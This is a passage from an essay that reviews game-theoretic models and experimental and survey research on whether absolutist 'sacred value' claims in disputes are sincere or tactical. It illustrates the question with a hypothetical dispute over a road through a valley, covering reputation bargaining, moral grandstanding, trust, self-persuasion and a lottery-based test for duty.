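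If no builder could be obstinate, ordinary landowners would get the full 60 almost at once, no matter how rare obstinate landowners were. Disputes over sacred land may often be close to this case, since few people expect a construction company to have sacred values.

The advantage depends on how much the obstinate people demand. Suppose obstinate landowners want 95 instead of 60. The builder would get only 5 by giving in, so he loses little by waiting, and a small chance that the landowner will concede is enough to keep him waiting. Because ordinary landowners concede so rarely, holding out is only weak evidence that a landowner is obstinate. By Levin's formula, the landowner now gives in at once 82% of the time, even though her side still has ten times as many obstinate people as his. A landowner who calls one burial ground sacred and bargains over the rest of the valley may therefore do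 better than one who calls the whole valley sacred.

Abreu and Gul also let obstinate people differ in what they demand, so ordinary people can choose whom to copy. Each additional imitator makes a demand less convincing, and moderate demands are easier to sustain than greedy ones. If the range of demands is wide enough and obstinate people are very rare, the delay almost disappears and equally patient bargainers split the 100 about evenly. Sacred values may not provide such a range, because hardly anyone believes that exactly half of a holy site is non-negotiable.

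### Experiments with obstinate computers

Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested the model in a laboratory. Each side made an initial demand, and if the two demands were incompatible, each could only hold out or give in. Some participants faced another person and others faced a computer that never conceded, without knowing which. These participants made the computer's demand more often than a control group who knew they were facing a person.

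According to Fanning and Wolitzky, many participants departed from the theory by asking for an equal split instead of copying the computer, and disputes lasted longer than the theory predicts. Embrey and colleagues also found that some people gave in to the computer's demand from the start. Such people make obstinacy more profitable, and an evolutionary model by Abreu and Sethi predicts that for each obstinate demand, some people will ask only for what it leaves.

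In *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types*, Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022) let participants change their demands during bargaining. Pairs took turns proposing how to divide a sum that shrank by 10% after each round. In some groups, two of the ten players were computers that always insisted on 70%, and the participants knew this. In half of the groups, either player in a pair could walk away, which gave each a third of the remaining sum.

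The option to walk away should discourage people from imitating obstinate bargainers, because someone who faces a demand for 70% can get more by leaving than by accepting the other 30%. The share of participants who opened by demanding 70% was 45% when nobody could walk away and 13% when they could. Some people kept making such demands even though the other side nearly always walked away. Heggedal and colleagues estimate that 10% to 13% of participants were truly obstinate, and that roughly another third imitated them when nobody could walk away.

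The option to leave didn't make the groups better off overall. People often walked away when accepting would have paid them more, apparently because they found the offers unfair, and this cancelled out the benefit of faster agreements. Any institution that gives people a way out of deadlock may have the same problem.

The 45% may overstate how often people would exaggerate sacred values. A button for demanding 70% made that demand stand out on the screen, although people rarely used it in groups without computers. Participants also didn't have to say anything false about their values, and many people who would press a button for 70% might hesitate to invent a family grave. Heggedal and colleagues also ran a version where people learned after each game whether they had faced a computer or a person. This made little difference to imitation, so the mild embarrassment of being found out doesn't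 seem to stop it.

Who imitates obstinate types may also depend on what people know about each other. In *Gender differences in bargaining with asymmetric information*, Malik, Mihm and colleagues found that men did so more than women when participants didn't know each other's gender, but not when they knew it.

People can also benefit from others' sincere refusals in experiments without computer players. Fanning and Kloosterman (2017), in *A simple experimental test of the Coase conjecture*, had one player make all the offers until the other accepted. The proposer didn't know how much the responder cared about fairness. The theory predicts that a responder who doesn't care about fairness can reject low offers and pass for someone who does, so proposers will offer equal payoffs almost immediately. The results strongly supported this prediction.

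### Unknown proportions and outside help

Abreu and Gul's model assumes that everyone knows how common obstinate people are. Heggedal and colleagues' results from groups without computers suggest that this matters. About one participant in ten seemed obstinate in those groups too, so others could have gained by imitating them when nobody could walk away. Yet only 11% demanded more than two-thirds, compared with 10% when people could walk away. The researchers think people didn't imitate because they had no shared idea of how many obstinate players there were. Each of these conditions had only 40 participants, so the comparison could have missed a moderate effect.

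A town arguing about a road is more like the groups without computers, since nobody has announced how many residents would refuse every offer. Imitation may therefore be less common than the model predicts until a well-known refusal gives people an example to copy.

Wolitzky instead calculates how much a bargainer can secure without knowing what the other side expects. If there is a 10% chance that announcing a demand will bind her to it, she can guarantee herself about 30% of the total against an ordinary opponent, or about 18% if the chance is 1%. To do so, she has to start by demanding that share and raise her demand over time to compensate for the delay.

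The model also assumes that obstinate people never change their demands. If the landowner lowered hers from 60 to 58, she would reveal that she was ordinary and would then have to accept 40 almost at once. For the same reason, neither side can suggest an even split, although both would prefer it to the dispute. Real bargainers haggle more than this. Fanning and Wolitzky note that in early experiments by Roth and Malouf, small changes in people's demands didn't lead to immediate agreement.

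Some people who seem obstinate may also be willing to take less than they demand. Abreu and Gul give the example of someone who would secretly accept anything above 80% of the share they ask for. An opponent who suspects this will make a lower offer instead of conceding. In another variant, some people hold out for a long time and then accept whatever the other side demands. If these people outnumber the truly obstinate, opponents do better by waiting. Baron and Leshner found that many people could think of exceptions to their absolute claims, so a road builder may have good reason to keep talking to a landowner who has said "never".

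A mediator can shorten disputes. In a model by Fanning, the mediator privately asks each side whether it would accept a compromise and announces the deal only if both say yes. For this to help, the mediator must sometimes stay silent even when both have agreed. Otherwise, a side that said yes would know from the silence that the other had refused, and refusing would again be a way to look obstinate.

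Outside evidence about what people really want is a less reliable remedy. In Basak's model, conclusive evidence leads to immediate agreement, but suggestive evidence can increase the waste.

Waiting can also help when people expect their losses from a dispute to change. In another of Fanning's models, two parties know that an election will affect how much each loses by resisting a deal. Both may hold out until then, hoping the other will end up in the weaker position. Proposing a compromise before the election doesn't help, because it only makes waiting safer for the other side.

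Finally, the model has only two parties, and neither can reach a deal without the other. In a committee that decides by majority, members can leave an obstinate colleague out and make a deal among themselves. Fanning and Wolitzky cite a model by Ma in which a member can gain from seeming less obstinate, because others are then more willing to include her. If she has a veto, the others can't leave her out, so they must offer her enough to win her consent or wait for her to give in.

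## Absolutism as a way to gain status in one's own group

A committee member who rejects every compromise may lose influence over the decision but still benefit, because the people she represents admire her for it. So far the reward for an absolute claim has come from the other side of the dispute, as when the landowner called her valley sacred so that the builder would offer more or go away. Her allies can also reward her for making that claim. If she tells a meeting of the road's opponents that no price would change her mind, they may applaud, choose her as their spokeswoman or trust her with their money, whether or not the builder believes her.

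Abolishing the veto therefore removes only one of the two rewards. Her allies are also less likely than the builder to find out whether she means it, since he can make her an offer, but they already agree with her and have little reason to test her.

### Grandstanding and outbidding

The philosophers Justin Tosi and Brandon Warmke call moral talk of this kind grandstanding. On their account, a grandstander says something in public in order to impress others with her moral qualities. Grubbs, Warmke and colleagues (2019), in *Moral grandstanding in public discourse*, compare this to lying. The words alone don't show whether someone is lying or grandstanding. Two people can say the same false sentence when only one of them means to deceive. In the same way, two people can give the same speech about the valley when only one of them wants applause.

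Some grandstanders are sincere, since someone can hold the valley sacred and still enjoy being the person who says so most forcefully. Others may not care about the valley at all.

When several people in a group want this kind of credit, they may try to outdo each other with stronger moral claims, which Tosi and Warmke call ramping up. *Moral grandstanding and political polarization* (Grubbs, Warmke and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which one person says that justice demands a minimum wage of $15 an hour, and another replies that $20 would be even more just. The others must then raise their own figure or accept that the second speaker seems to care more about the poor, and anyone with doubts risks looking like a traitor.

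One opponent of the road might refuse to sell for $5,000, and others might name higher figures until someone refuses to sell for any sum. Nobody can outdo that on price, but opponents can still compete for status by extending the claim from the burial ground to the whole valley, or by being angrier at anyone who talks to the builder.

These bids cost very little while nobody is making offers. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a member would secretly sell for $10,000 and values the applause at $50. Once she has called the land sacred, her allies would punish her for backing down, so she would have to turn down an offer of $12,000, forgoing a $2,000 gain. If the chance of such an offer is one in 1,000, the claim costs her $2 on average and she makes it. If the builder is already buying land nearby and the chance is one in 20, the claim costs her $100 on average and she keeps quiet. We should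 therefore expect people to make absolute claims most freely before anyone makes an offer, and some of them will regret it when the offers come.

### Surveys of the motive

Grubbs and colleagues wrote a questionnaire to measure how much people want status from moral talk. Six items, such as "My moral/political beliefs should be inspiring to others," concern prestige, or winning admiration. The other four concern dominance, or putting people down, for example by making opponents ashamed of their beliefs. On a seven-point scale, average scores were between 4 and 5 for prestige and around 2.4 for dominance.

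Most of the surveys also asked how often people had experienced ten kinds of conflict over politics or morality, such as losing friends or fighting on social media. These are the correlations with each motive:

| Sample | People | Prestige and conflict | Dominance and conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, first group | 361 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Students, second group | 356 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| American adults | 1,063 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
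| Online workers | 499 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| American adults, later survey | 2,519 | 0.21 | 0.38 |

A correlation of 0.21 means the motive accounts for about 4% of the differences in how much conflict people report, and 0.37 means about 14%. Left-wing and right-wing respondents had similar scores, but people at either end of the political spectrum reported stronger prestige motives than those in the middle.

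Conflict is a drawback, so the argument also needs evidence of a benefit. In another sample of 2,000 adults, people with stronger prestige motives more often said they had grown closer to others over political or moral issues (a correlation of 0.36). When Grubbs and colleagues surveyed the online workers again a month later, prestige motives predicted growing closer to a friend, and dominance motives predicted conflict. Neither motive predicted the other outcome. This roughly fits the idea that some people use moral talk to win over allies and others use it to attack opponents. The effects were small, and only 296 of the 499 workers answered the second survey.

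*Moral grandstanding, narcissism, and self-reported responses to the COVID-19 crisis* (Grubbs, James and colleagues, 2022) reports a nine-month follow-up of 1,533 of the 2,519 people in the largest sample. Those with stronger dominance motives in August 2019 reported more conflict over Covid in May 2020, even after the researchers accounted for their earlier conflicts. Prestige motives did not predict this conflict once the analysis included the other variables. The researchers hadn't registered their hypotheses in advance, and people with strong dominance motives were more likely to drop out.

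The evidence on outbidding is weaker. In the 2020 paper, people with stronger prestige motives tended to hold more extreme political views, with correlations of about 0.2 among students and 0.09 to 0.13 among adults. Grubbs and colleagues found that their data fit better with grandstanding leading to extremism than with the reverse, but a single survey can't establish which came first. These results are also weak evidence of exaggeration, because people who take extreme positions only to impress their friends have no reason to do so on an anonymous questionnaire. The respondents probably believed their answers, perhaps because they had persuaded themselves.

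All of these results rely on people reporting their own motives, and few of us would readily admit to moralizing for applause. A sincere campaigner would also agree with many of the prestige items. One item measures whether respondents hope other people will come to share their beliefs, and it would be odd to campaign for the valley without hoping for that. In the largest sample, prestige scores correlated at 0.46 with a measure of wanting to correct other people's views, but at only 0.29 with a general measure of seeking status, so the scale probably measures a good deal of ordinary conviction as well as vanity. A later survey of 8,420 adults in four European countries, described in PsyPost's *Young men use moral outrage to claim status in political debates*, used the same questionnaire and has the same weakness.

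None of the American surveys asked whether people called their positions non-negotiable. Niazi (2026) reviews research on status and the brain in *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* and treats a link between status seeking and absolutism about sacred values as a hypothesis that nobody has demonstrated.

### Why refusing to calculate earns trust

Allies decide whom to rely on as well as whom to admire, and they may have good reason to prefer someone who won't even consider a trade. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak proposed a model of this in 2015.

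Imagine that Carla and Ben are fighting the road together, and that every month the builder sends Carla a sealed envelope with an offer to change sides. She can throw it away unopened, or open it and then decide. Ben sees which she does, and he can end the partnership. Let $a$ be what the partnership is worth to Carla each month and $w$ the chance that it survives to the next. The offer is small, $T_L$, with probability $q$, and otherwise large, $T_H$. If Ben leaves whenever she opens an envelope or changes sides, Carla does best to stay loyal without looking when

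$$\frac{a}{1-w} \geq qT_L + (1-q)T_H$$

The left side is the total value of the partnership, and the right side is what she would get on average by selling out. If Ben lets her open the envelopes, she will stay loyal every month only if

$$\frac{a}{1-w} \geq T_H$$

This is harder to satisfy because the partnership must be worth more than the largest offer, not just the average one. If $a$ is 1 and $w$ is 0.9, the partnership is worth 10. If nine in ten offers are worth 2 and one in ten is worth 50, the average offer is 6.8, so Carla prefers to stay if she never looks. If she does look, she will leave when the offer of 50 arrives.

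Ben should leave a partner who opens the envelopes if her betrayal would hurt him enough. Suppose she has a 90% chance of staying loyal each month, and he gains 1 when she does and loses 20 when she sells out. He can then expect $0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 20 = -1.1$ a month. This may help to explain the finding by Tetlock and colleagues that people are outraged when someone merely considers a forbidden trade. A person who considers an offer and refuses it might accept a better one.

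Like her promise to her congregation, Carla's refusal to look makes her reliable but doesn't show that she has no price, since she would take 50 if she knew about it. The model also works only if Ben can see whether she looked. If she can steam open the envelopes at home, throwing them away in front of him is no evidence that she didn't look.

Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues tested the idea in 2016 with experiments in which people could check what helping someone else would cost them before deciding whether to help. People checked less often when others could see whether they had checked. Those who helped without checking earned more trust, and they were also more trustworthy when they later had the chance to keep someone else's money. So the signal was informative even though some people sent it for effect.

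In experiments published the same year, Everett, Pizarro and Crockett found that people trusted someone who refused to sacrifice one person to save several more than someone who would do it, and handed over more money to those who refused. A much larger study by Everett and others, covering 22 countries during the pandemic, found that people also put less trust in leaders who would harm some people for the greater good. But they put more trust in leaders who would help people impartially, wherever they lived, which is also a way of weighing consequences. People seem to object to particular calculations, such as those that might one day justify harming them, more than to calculation in general.

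### Refusing good excuses

Groups often withhold trust even from members who break a rule for a good reason. Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues argue in *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* (2026) that groups do this because good reasons are easy to fake. In their model, people first decide whether to contribute to a common effort, which demands too much of those in genuine hardship to be worthwhile for them. Others then decide whom to trust. Patient people are more likely both to contribute and to repay trust, so a contribution is evidence of reliability.

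Suppose the road's opponents hold a vigil in the valley. A lenient group trusts members who stay away with a plausible excuse, while a strict group trusts only those who come. Leniency works only if enough of the excused members would repay trust, which requires

$$\frac{pR}{p + (1-p)\varepsilon F} \geq \frac{c}{b}$$

Here $p$ is the share of members in real hardship, $R$ the share of all members who would repay trust, $F$ the share who would skip the vigil without a good reason, and $\varepsilon$ the chance that a false excuse succeeds. Trusting someone means giving up $c$, and getting back $b$ if they repay the trust.

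With invented numbers, let 5% of members be in hardship and let two-thirds of all members repay trust, which is worth giving if at least a third of those who receive it repay. If false excuses succeed 24% of the time, about 22% of members will skip the vigil when they could have come. Half of the excused members are then faking, and exactly a third of the whole excused group would repay. If false excuses succeed any more often, the lenient group can no longer afford to trust people with excuses. The strict group still can trust those who come, since about four in five of them would repay. (This assumes that members' patience varies evenly from none to complete, and that coming to the vigil costs a sixth of what being trusted is worth, or two-thirds for someone in hardship.)

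Strictness makes half of the members in hardship attend the vigil when everyone would be better off if they stayed at home. Lie-Panis and colleagues expect groups to be strict despite this harm when excuses are hard to check or members don't know each other well.

The vigil can earn people trust even if it does no good. Lie-Panis and colleagues show that their conditions for trust stay the same when the contribution helps nobody, as with some displays of loyalty. So a group could sensibly demand that its members refuse a compromise that would have suited everyone, because the refusal shows who is reliable. However, this is a theoretical result without new data, and it concerns people who make some sacrifice to keep to a rule. Declaring the valley sacred at a meeting takes much less effort than standing in it all night, and the model gives no reason to trust someone for the declaration alone.

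### Enforcing a rule one doubts

Members who worry that their own declarations seem insincere can attack someone else for lacking commitment. In 2009, Willer, Kuwabara and Macy studied this in experiments where people rated wines or an academic text. Participants who had gone along with their group's opinion under social pressure then publicly criticized a lone dissenter. The researchers call this false enforcement and explain it as an attempt to look like a true believer instead of a conformist. In another experiment, observers took enforcement as a sign of genuine support.

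If the same thing happens among the road's opponents, a group could treat the valley as sacred even though hardly any of its members believe it is. Each member who privately favours a deal would hear the others denounce deals, conclude that she is alone, and join in. The experiments show that people do this when judging a glass of wine, with very little at stake. They don't show how long a group would keep it up once members began to confide in each other, or once the builder privately offered them real money.

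Social media makes allies' approval visible and immediate. Brady and colleagues (2021) examined 12.7 million posts by 7,331 Twitter users and found that people who received more likes and shares for expressing outrage were more likely to express it later. Two experiments with 240 people supported the view that the feedback caused this. In networks where outrage was already common, users responded less to feedback and seemed to follow the local norm. In a 2023 study, Brady and others asked people how outraged they had been when they wrote particular posts, and found that readers consistently overestimated the writers' outrage. This mistake would make false enforcement more likely, since users would think their allies are more extreme than they are.

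How a platform selects posts also matters. Milli and colleagues reported in 2025 that Twitter's engagement-based ranking showed users more angry and hostile political posts than a chronological feed did, although users didn't prefer the political posts it selected. Someone can be furious about a road and still name a price for accepting it, but an angry post that rules out any compromise probably earns more approval from allies than one that offers terms.

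### The defence of public moral talk

The philosophers Neil Levy and Evan Westra have defended public moral signalling against this sort of criticism. Levy argued in 2021 that signalling gives people evidence. If many of our neighbours confidently say that the valley is sacred, we have some reason to take the idea more seriously than if only one did. Their motive for speaking matters less than whether they would have said the same thing if they didn't believe it.

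A moral statement can be informative even when the speaker wants credit for it. If a member loves applause but would never praise something she doesn't believe in, her praise is as informative as a modest member's. Such statements are weaker evidence when people outbid each other. If 40 neighbours call the valley sacred after thinking about it separately, that is a lot of evidence. But if only the first three meant it and the rest were afraid to say anything less, a newcomer should count something closer to three. Studies of false enforcement and online outrage suggest that people do exaggerate out of fear in this way, but they can't establish how common it is.

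Westra, also writing in 2021, argues that signalling can help better norms spread. People often follow a norm because they think others expect it, so public statements can change behaviour even if some of the speakers are hypocrites. A newcomer who hears everyone condemn driving over the graves will probably stop doing it. But false enforcement works the same way, and it can preserve a norm that most members would like to drop. Whether signalling does good depends mainly on the norm.

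In the pandemic survey, how often people posted about Covid on social media was almost unrelated to whether they wore masks and washed their hands more (a correlation of 0.01), and people who posted more kept slightly less distance from others. This is only weak evidence that public moral talk is a poor guide to private conduct, because the survey didn't record what the posts argued for. Someone who posts against lockdowns and then visits friends is acting consistently. A fairer test would compare what people said with whether they acted on it.

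Accusing people of grandstanding can also do harm. PsyPost's *What is virtue signaling* points out that people often use the phrase "virtue signalling" to make an opponent look shallow and self-serving. The accusation is no harder to make than an absolute claim. If the builder says that the family with the grave only wants attention, they can't refute him by insisting that they are sincere, because a grandstander would say the same.

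## Whether sincere and tactical claims can be told apart in principle

When a resident says that no price would make her give up the valley, "is she sincere?" can mean several things. Does she believe it now? Would she turn down a real and large offer? Did she come to believe it because the belief was useful? It is natural to expect a believer to refuse every offer and a bluffer to have a price, but the answers can differ in any combination. Consider four opponents of the road:

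- Carla never thought the land sacred, but she will refuse anything the builder can pay because of the promise she made to her congregation.
- Ruth grew up beside her family's graves and has always thought that selling them would be wrong. When her son needs an operation she can't afford, she sells.
- David volunteered to speak for the road's opponents because he enjoys public speaking. After a year of telling audiences that the valley is beyond price, he believes it and would turn down a fortune.
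- Helen runs a guesthouse with a view of the valley. She came to think of the valley as sacred soon after the road threatened her business. She means it, but nobody has made her an offer, and $50,000 would change her mind.

| | Believes it now | Would refuse a large offer | Came to believe it because it was useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | No | Yes | Has no such belief |
| Ruth | Yes | No | No |
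| David | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Helen | Yes | No | Yes |

Which answer matters depends on who is asking. A builder deciding whether to make another offer should treat Carla and David alike, since both will refuse. A committee that wants to spare people from acting against their conscience should care about Ruth, David and Helen, but not Carla. If the committee worries that its rewards are creating believers, it should look most closely at people like David and Helen, even though neither is lying.

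### The argument that the distinction collapses

Some people would say that looking for tactical claims is futile even with perfect access to everyone's mind. Claims persuade better when the speaker believes them, and people tend to come to believe claims that serve them, so useful claims tend to become sincere. If a committee offers a veto for sacred values and then searches for liars, it may find almost none, even though most of the claims exist because of the veto.

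*The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (von Hippel and Trivers, 2011) argues that self-deception evolved because it helps people deceive others. Someone who believes her own falsehood doesn't show the signs that give a liar away, and she saves the mental effort of keeping the truth and the story apart. People may also punish her less if they find out, since someone who sells what she called sacred can truthfully say that she meant it at the time. This gives an evolutionary reason to expect that people who exaggerate a sacred value for tactical reasons may come to believe the exaggeration.

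Bluffing has an advantage over sincere belief because a bluffer can back down. Suppose a landowner demands 60 out of 100 from a builder. If she is bluffing, she can always give in and take 40, so a bluff that works half the time gets her 50 on average. If she sincerely believes that she must not accept less than 60, she gets nothing whenever the builder refuses. The belief would leave her better off than bluffing only if it raised her chance of success from 50% to more than 83%.

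A belief like Helen's would do better, because it would keep her convincing for as long as the builder might give in, and then let her accept a decent offer. So even if people do come to believe whatever serves them, we should expect many of them to be sincere and still accept a good enough offer.

### Whether believers are more persuasive

Some experimental evidence suggests that believing a claim helps people persuade others of it. *persuasion and self persuasion* (2020) describes a laboratory study in which people tried to convince others that they had done well on an intellectual test. The researchers manipulated people's confidence in their performance, and more confident people were more persuasive, both in what they said and in how they came across.

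The evidence from outside the laboratory is weaker. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) studied debating tournaments, where organizers assign sides at random. Debaters whose beliefs were one standard deviation more favourable to their assigned side scored about 0.03 higher with the judges. This difference was only marginally significant, and it is very small whether the unit is a point on the judges' scale or a standard deviation.

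Debates may be a poor setting for finding this effect, though. Everyone knows the sides were assigned at random, so a debater gains little by seeming sincere, whereas a builder listening to a landowner cares a great deal about whether she is sincere.

Robert Frank made a related argument about emotions in his 1988 book *Passions within Reason*. A person with a temper may spend more on punishing a thief than the stolen goods were worth. If thieves can see this in advance, they leave her alone, so her anger protects her much as a binding commitment would, though she never arranged one. This protection works only because strong feelings show in people's faces and voices in ways that are hard to fake.

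Frank thought the signs of honesty could be faked. If nearly everyone were honest, nobody would look closely and pretenders would do well. As pretenders became more common, people would look harder and catch more of them. He therefore expected honest people and pretenders to coexist.

The premise that belief makes a speaker more convincing is an odd basis for arguing that sincere and tactical claims can't be told apart. It holds only if listeners can sometimes notice when belief is missing. If they never could, a bluffer would be just as convincing without deceiving herself.

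### Whether advocates come to believe their claims

The tournaments provide better evidence on this premise. Schwardmann and colleagues surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries, who learned the topic and their side only 15 minutes before a debate. Just before speaking, the debaters could win a prize for accurately estimating how likely certain claims were to be true, such as that more than 35% of British respondents to a survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area. They also estimated the chance that the side proposing the motion would win most of the debates in other rooms, and divided up to 10 euros between a neutral charity and one related to the topic.

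On average, debaters on the two sides began the tournament with the same beliefs about the facts. After 15 minutes of preparation they were 7.2 percentage points apart, each side leaning towards the facts that suited it. They were also 5.9 points apart on who would win in the other rooms. After an hour of hearing each other's arguments, the gaps were 5.1 and 7.9 points, and neither change was statistically significant. Raising the prize from 5 to 50 euros made no clear difference. The gap in factual beliefs was about 10 points among the less experienced debaters and 4 among the others, but experience didn't narrow the gap in predictions about who would win.

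The debaters were assigned their sides at random, so these gaps must have come from their roles. But the gaps are small. Both sides moved by about the same amount, so a 7-point gap means a typical debater moved less than four points out of 100. Schwardmann and colleagues put the average effect at about a fifth of what laboratory studies found.

The donations are the study's closest measure of values, and they moved least. Before the debate, the two sides differed by about a tenth of a step on a nine-step scale, which could easily be chance. Afterward they differed by a fifth of a step, which probably wasn't chance. The online tournaments may have understated the pre-debate difference, because debaters answered the donation question last and in a hurry. Giving a cause slightly more money also doesn't show that a debater considers it beyond price.

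The study also leaves some doubt about why the beliefs changed. Debaters thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and this imbalance accounted for 14% of the shift in factual beliefs and 44% of the shift in predictions about who would win. Part of the effect may therefore be a by-product of preparing a case, which would occur even if believing the case didn't help the speaker. David spent a year collecting reasons to protect the valley and very little time on reasons to build the road, so he could have come to believe his case even if the belief never improved his speeches.

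*The Automatic Influence of Advocacy on Lawyers and Novices* (Melnikoff and Strohminger, 2020) found that people's judgments can shift even when their advocacy involves no arguments. In the first experiment, participants learned that they would prosecute or defend Harrison, a finance chief accused of stealing $1.5 million. The researchers told them whether he had done it. "Defending" him meant pressing the space bar to make the word "guilty" disappear from a screen, and "prosecuting" him meant doing the same to the word "innocent".

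Participants then rated how far various good and bad deeds reflected Harrison's true self. Defenders thought the good deeds were truer to him than the bad ones (7.17 against 4.79), while prosecutors thought the opposite (5.85 against 6.44). Switching sides shifted the difference between the two ratings by about 3 points, while learning that he had stolen the money shifted it by only about 1.5.

Lawyers showed the bias too. In a sample of about 200, some imagined representing a man accused of publishing trade secrets and others imagined representing the company suing him. The two groups differed by about 1.5 points on the same comparison. The difference was about 0.9 in another sample of about 200 lawyers, who could win $200 for correctly guessing whether he had stolen the secrets. Spamann (2024) found biased predictions among students in a classroom exercise, and reminding them that prediction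 requires more neutrality than advocacy didn't reduce the bias.

Participants' treatment of other people changed as well as their opinions. In another of Melnikoff and Strohminger's experiments, participants who expected to campaign for or against another player first decided how much to fine that player for cheating in a quiz. Those about to campaign against the player fined them 4.2 cents per dishonest answer, compared with 3.0 cents for those about to campaign in their favor. The difference could reflect ordinary hostility to a rival as well as a changed belief about the player's character.

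The studies suggest that taking a side changes what people believe, usually by a modest amount and without their noticing. They don't show that it turns someone who would compromise on a value into an absolutist. They lasted hours or days, and they measured beliefs about facts, arguments and character. Years of campaigning might have a much larger effect, or the effect might level off early.

Researchers also couldn't study sacred values by offering prizes for accuracy, because there is no correct answer to compare with Helen's claim that the valley is beyond price.

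### Why believers avoid finding out

Helen might not know the answer herself. Bénabou and Tirole's 2011 paper *Identity, Morals, and Taboos* assumes that people have imperfect access to their own deep values and infer them from what they have done. A belief such as "I am someone who would never sell" is then an asset, so people invest in it by acting consistently with it and avoid acts that would damage it.

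Asking for a price can be one of those acts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Helen thinks there is an 80% chance that she would never sell. Certainty would be worth $10,000 to her in self-respect, and lower confidence is worth proportionately less. People who would never sell don't ask what the builder is paying, whereas half of the others do. If Helen doesn't ask, her confidence rises to

$$\frac{0.8}{0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.5} \approx 89\%$$

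which is worth about $8,900. If she does ask, she learns that she isn't the person she hoped she was, and the whole amount is gone. So the question costs her $8,900 even if the builder's answer is that he pays nothing.

This resembles the story of the sealed envelopes, in which Carla refused to look at offers so that Ben would trust her. But Helen needs to convince herself, so she has a reason not to ask even when nobody else could find out. This would also explain how she can keep believing that no amount of money would change her mind when $50,000 would.

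In this example, someone completely certain of her values could ask the price without changing her opinion of herself. A person who angrily refuses to discuss money may therefore be protecting a belief she partly doubts. It is hard to give a yes-or-no answer about whether she believes her claim, because she is 80% or 89% sure and stays that sure partly by not checking.

### When a useful value weakens or spreads

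People's commitment to a sacred value can also erode when they see others invoke it for money or reputation, according to research by Rachel Ruttan and Loran Nordgren that Ruttan (2021) discusses in *Instrumental use erodes sacred values*. Gallagher's *Rachel Ruttan on Business' Role in Eroding Sacred Values* describes seven studies of this effect, in which participants saw companies and other organizations promote values such as patriotism or diversity for their own benefit.

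Ruttan and Nordgren studied onlookers, not claimants. If claimants reacted the same way, profitable claims would become less sincere over time, contrary to the argument that the distinction collapses. But David could become more convinced with every speech while his neighbours, who see how the valley helps his career, care about it less. Just as many people might then make sacred claims while fewer believe them.

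Claimants may infer their own values from their behaviour, as an onlooker would and as Bénabou and Tirole assume people do. If so, a woman who notices that she calls the valley sacred only when money is at stake may conclude that it doesn't matter much to her. The experiments on onlookers don't settle this because the participants observed other people's conduct, not their own.

Dehghani and colleagues' 2010 study of Iranians shows that an issue can become sacred quickly. A small but significant share of respondents treated Iran's nuclear energy programme as a sacred value. Among them, adding economic incentives or threats of sanctions to a proposed deal increased anger and disapproval. The researchers didn't find this pattern for nuclear weapons. Ginges, Atran and colleagues had found a similar reaction to money in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, but the disputed issues there were much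 older.

The Iranian government had obvious reasons to present nuclear energy as a national right. If its campaign helped to make the issue sacred, the belief arose because it was useful to officials rather than to the citizens who were angry about the deal. Those citizens could be entirely sincere. We can't tell from the study how much the campaign contributed, and the deals were hypothetical.

Whether a belief arose because it was useful therefore depends on whom it had to be useful to. If advantages to our ancestors count, Frank's account would make almost any moral anger tactical, and the label would no longer separate tactical people from sincere ones. A more sensible question is whether this person would hold the belief if it had never brought her any advantage. Random assignment can answer that on average for a group of debaters, but not for David, because nobody can observe what he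 would have believed if he hadn't spent the year giving the speeches.

### Varying the chance that a choice takes effect

Chen and Schonger proposed a test for a sense of duty in people's choices. A person makes a choice, and a lottery decides whether it takes effect. If it doesn't, a fixed outcome occurs whatever she chose. The researcher then varies the odds. Someone who cares only about results should make the same choice at any odds above zero, because her choice affects the result only when it takes effect. Someone who also thinks it wrong to make a certain choice may choose differently as the odds change.

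Suppose the builder offers a resident $M$ for a signature that would let the road through. She would regard the road as a loss of $L$, and she would feel worse by $D$ for having signed, even if nothing came of it. If the signature takes effect with probability $p$, she signs when

$$p(M - L) > D$$

Suppose the offer is $10,000, the loss from the road is $4,000 and the wrongness of signing is equivalent to a $3,000 loss for her. If her signature is certain to count, she signs because her $6,000 gain exceeds the $3,000 wrongness of signing. If it has a 10% chance of counting, her expected gain is $600, so she refuses. Her neighbour would lose $7,000 from the road but feels nothing about the act of signing, so he signs in both cases.

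If someone's choice changes with the odds that it will take effect, something other than the results must matter to her. This inference assumes only that she prefers a higher chance of the outcome she likes better, which is a weak assumption that can hold even if she handles probabilities imperfectly. However, people may also think less carefully about a choice that will probably never take effect.

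The test can't identify an absolutist. If Ruth would never sign for any amount of money, she refuses at all odds, but so does a neighbour who feels no duty and would lose $20,000 from the road. The test detects duty only in people who would trade at some odds, and their claims to an absolute value are false if taken literally.

The test also can't distinguish duty from a wish to look good. A resident who enjoys applause gets it for refusing whether or not her signature would have counted, and she gives up very little by refusing when it probably wouldn't. She will switch to signing as the odds that it counts rise, just as a dutiful person might. Keeping the choice secret removes the applause but not the self-respect that Helen was protecting. David and a lifelong believer with the same feelings would choose alike, so the test gives no information about where a sense of duty came from.

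By the same reasoning, experiments that use lotteries to make large offers affordable can produce misleading refusals. A researcher could offer someone $100,000 with a 1% chance that the deal takes effect, at an average cost of at most $1,000. This would allow larger stakes than the very small ones in the auction of values run by Berns and colleagues. But the resident in the example refuses when the deal has a 10% chance of taking effect and signs when it is certain, so an experiment with long odds would record her as refusing $10,000 when she would have accepted a firm offer.

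### What an outsider can check

Of the three things people mean by sincerity, an outsider can observe only one in a particular person: the response to a real and large offer. If Helen takes $50,000, she had a price, at least on that day. If she refuses, we learn only that this offer wasn't enough, not whether any offer would be or why she refused. She might be holding out for more, or she might have made a promise like Carla's. Her answer could also change with her circumstances, as Ruth's would have when her son fell ill.

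A real offer can test whether a person would trade away a value she calls sacred, but someone has to be willing to pay if she says yes, and a committee may have to decide about a veto before anyone has made an offer. Courts that grant conscience exemptions have an even harder task, because they must infer what a person believes now from what she says and does.

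## Checking sincerity by inquiry

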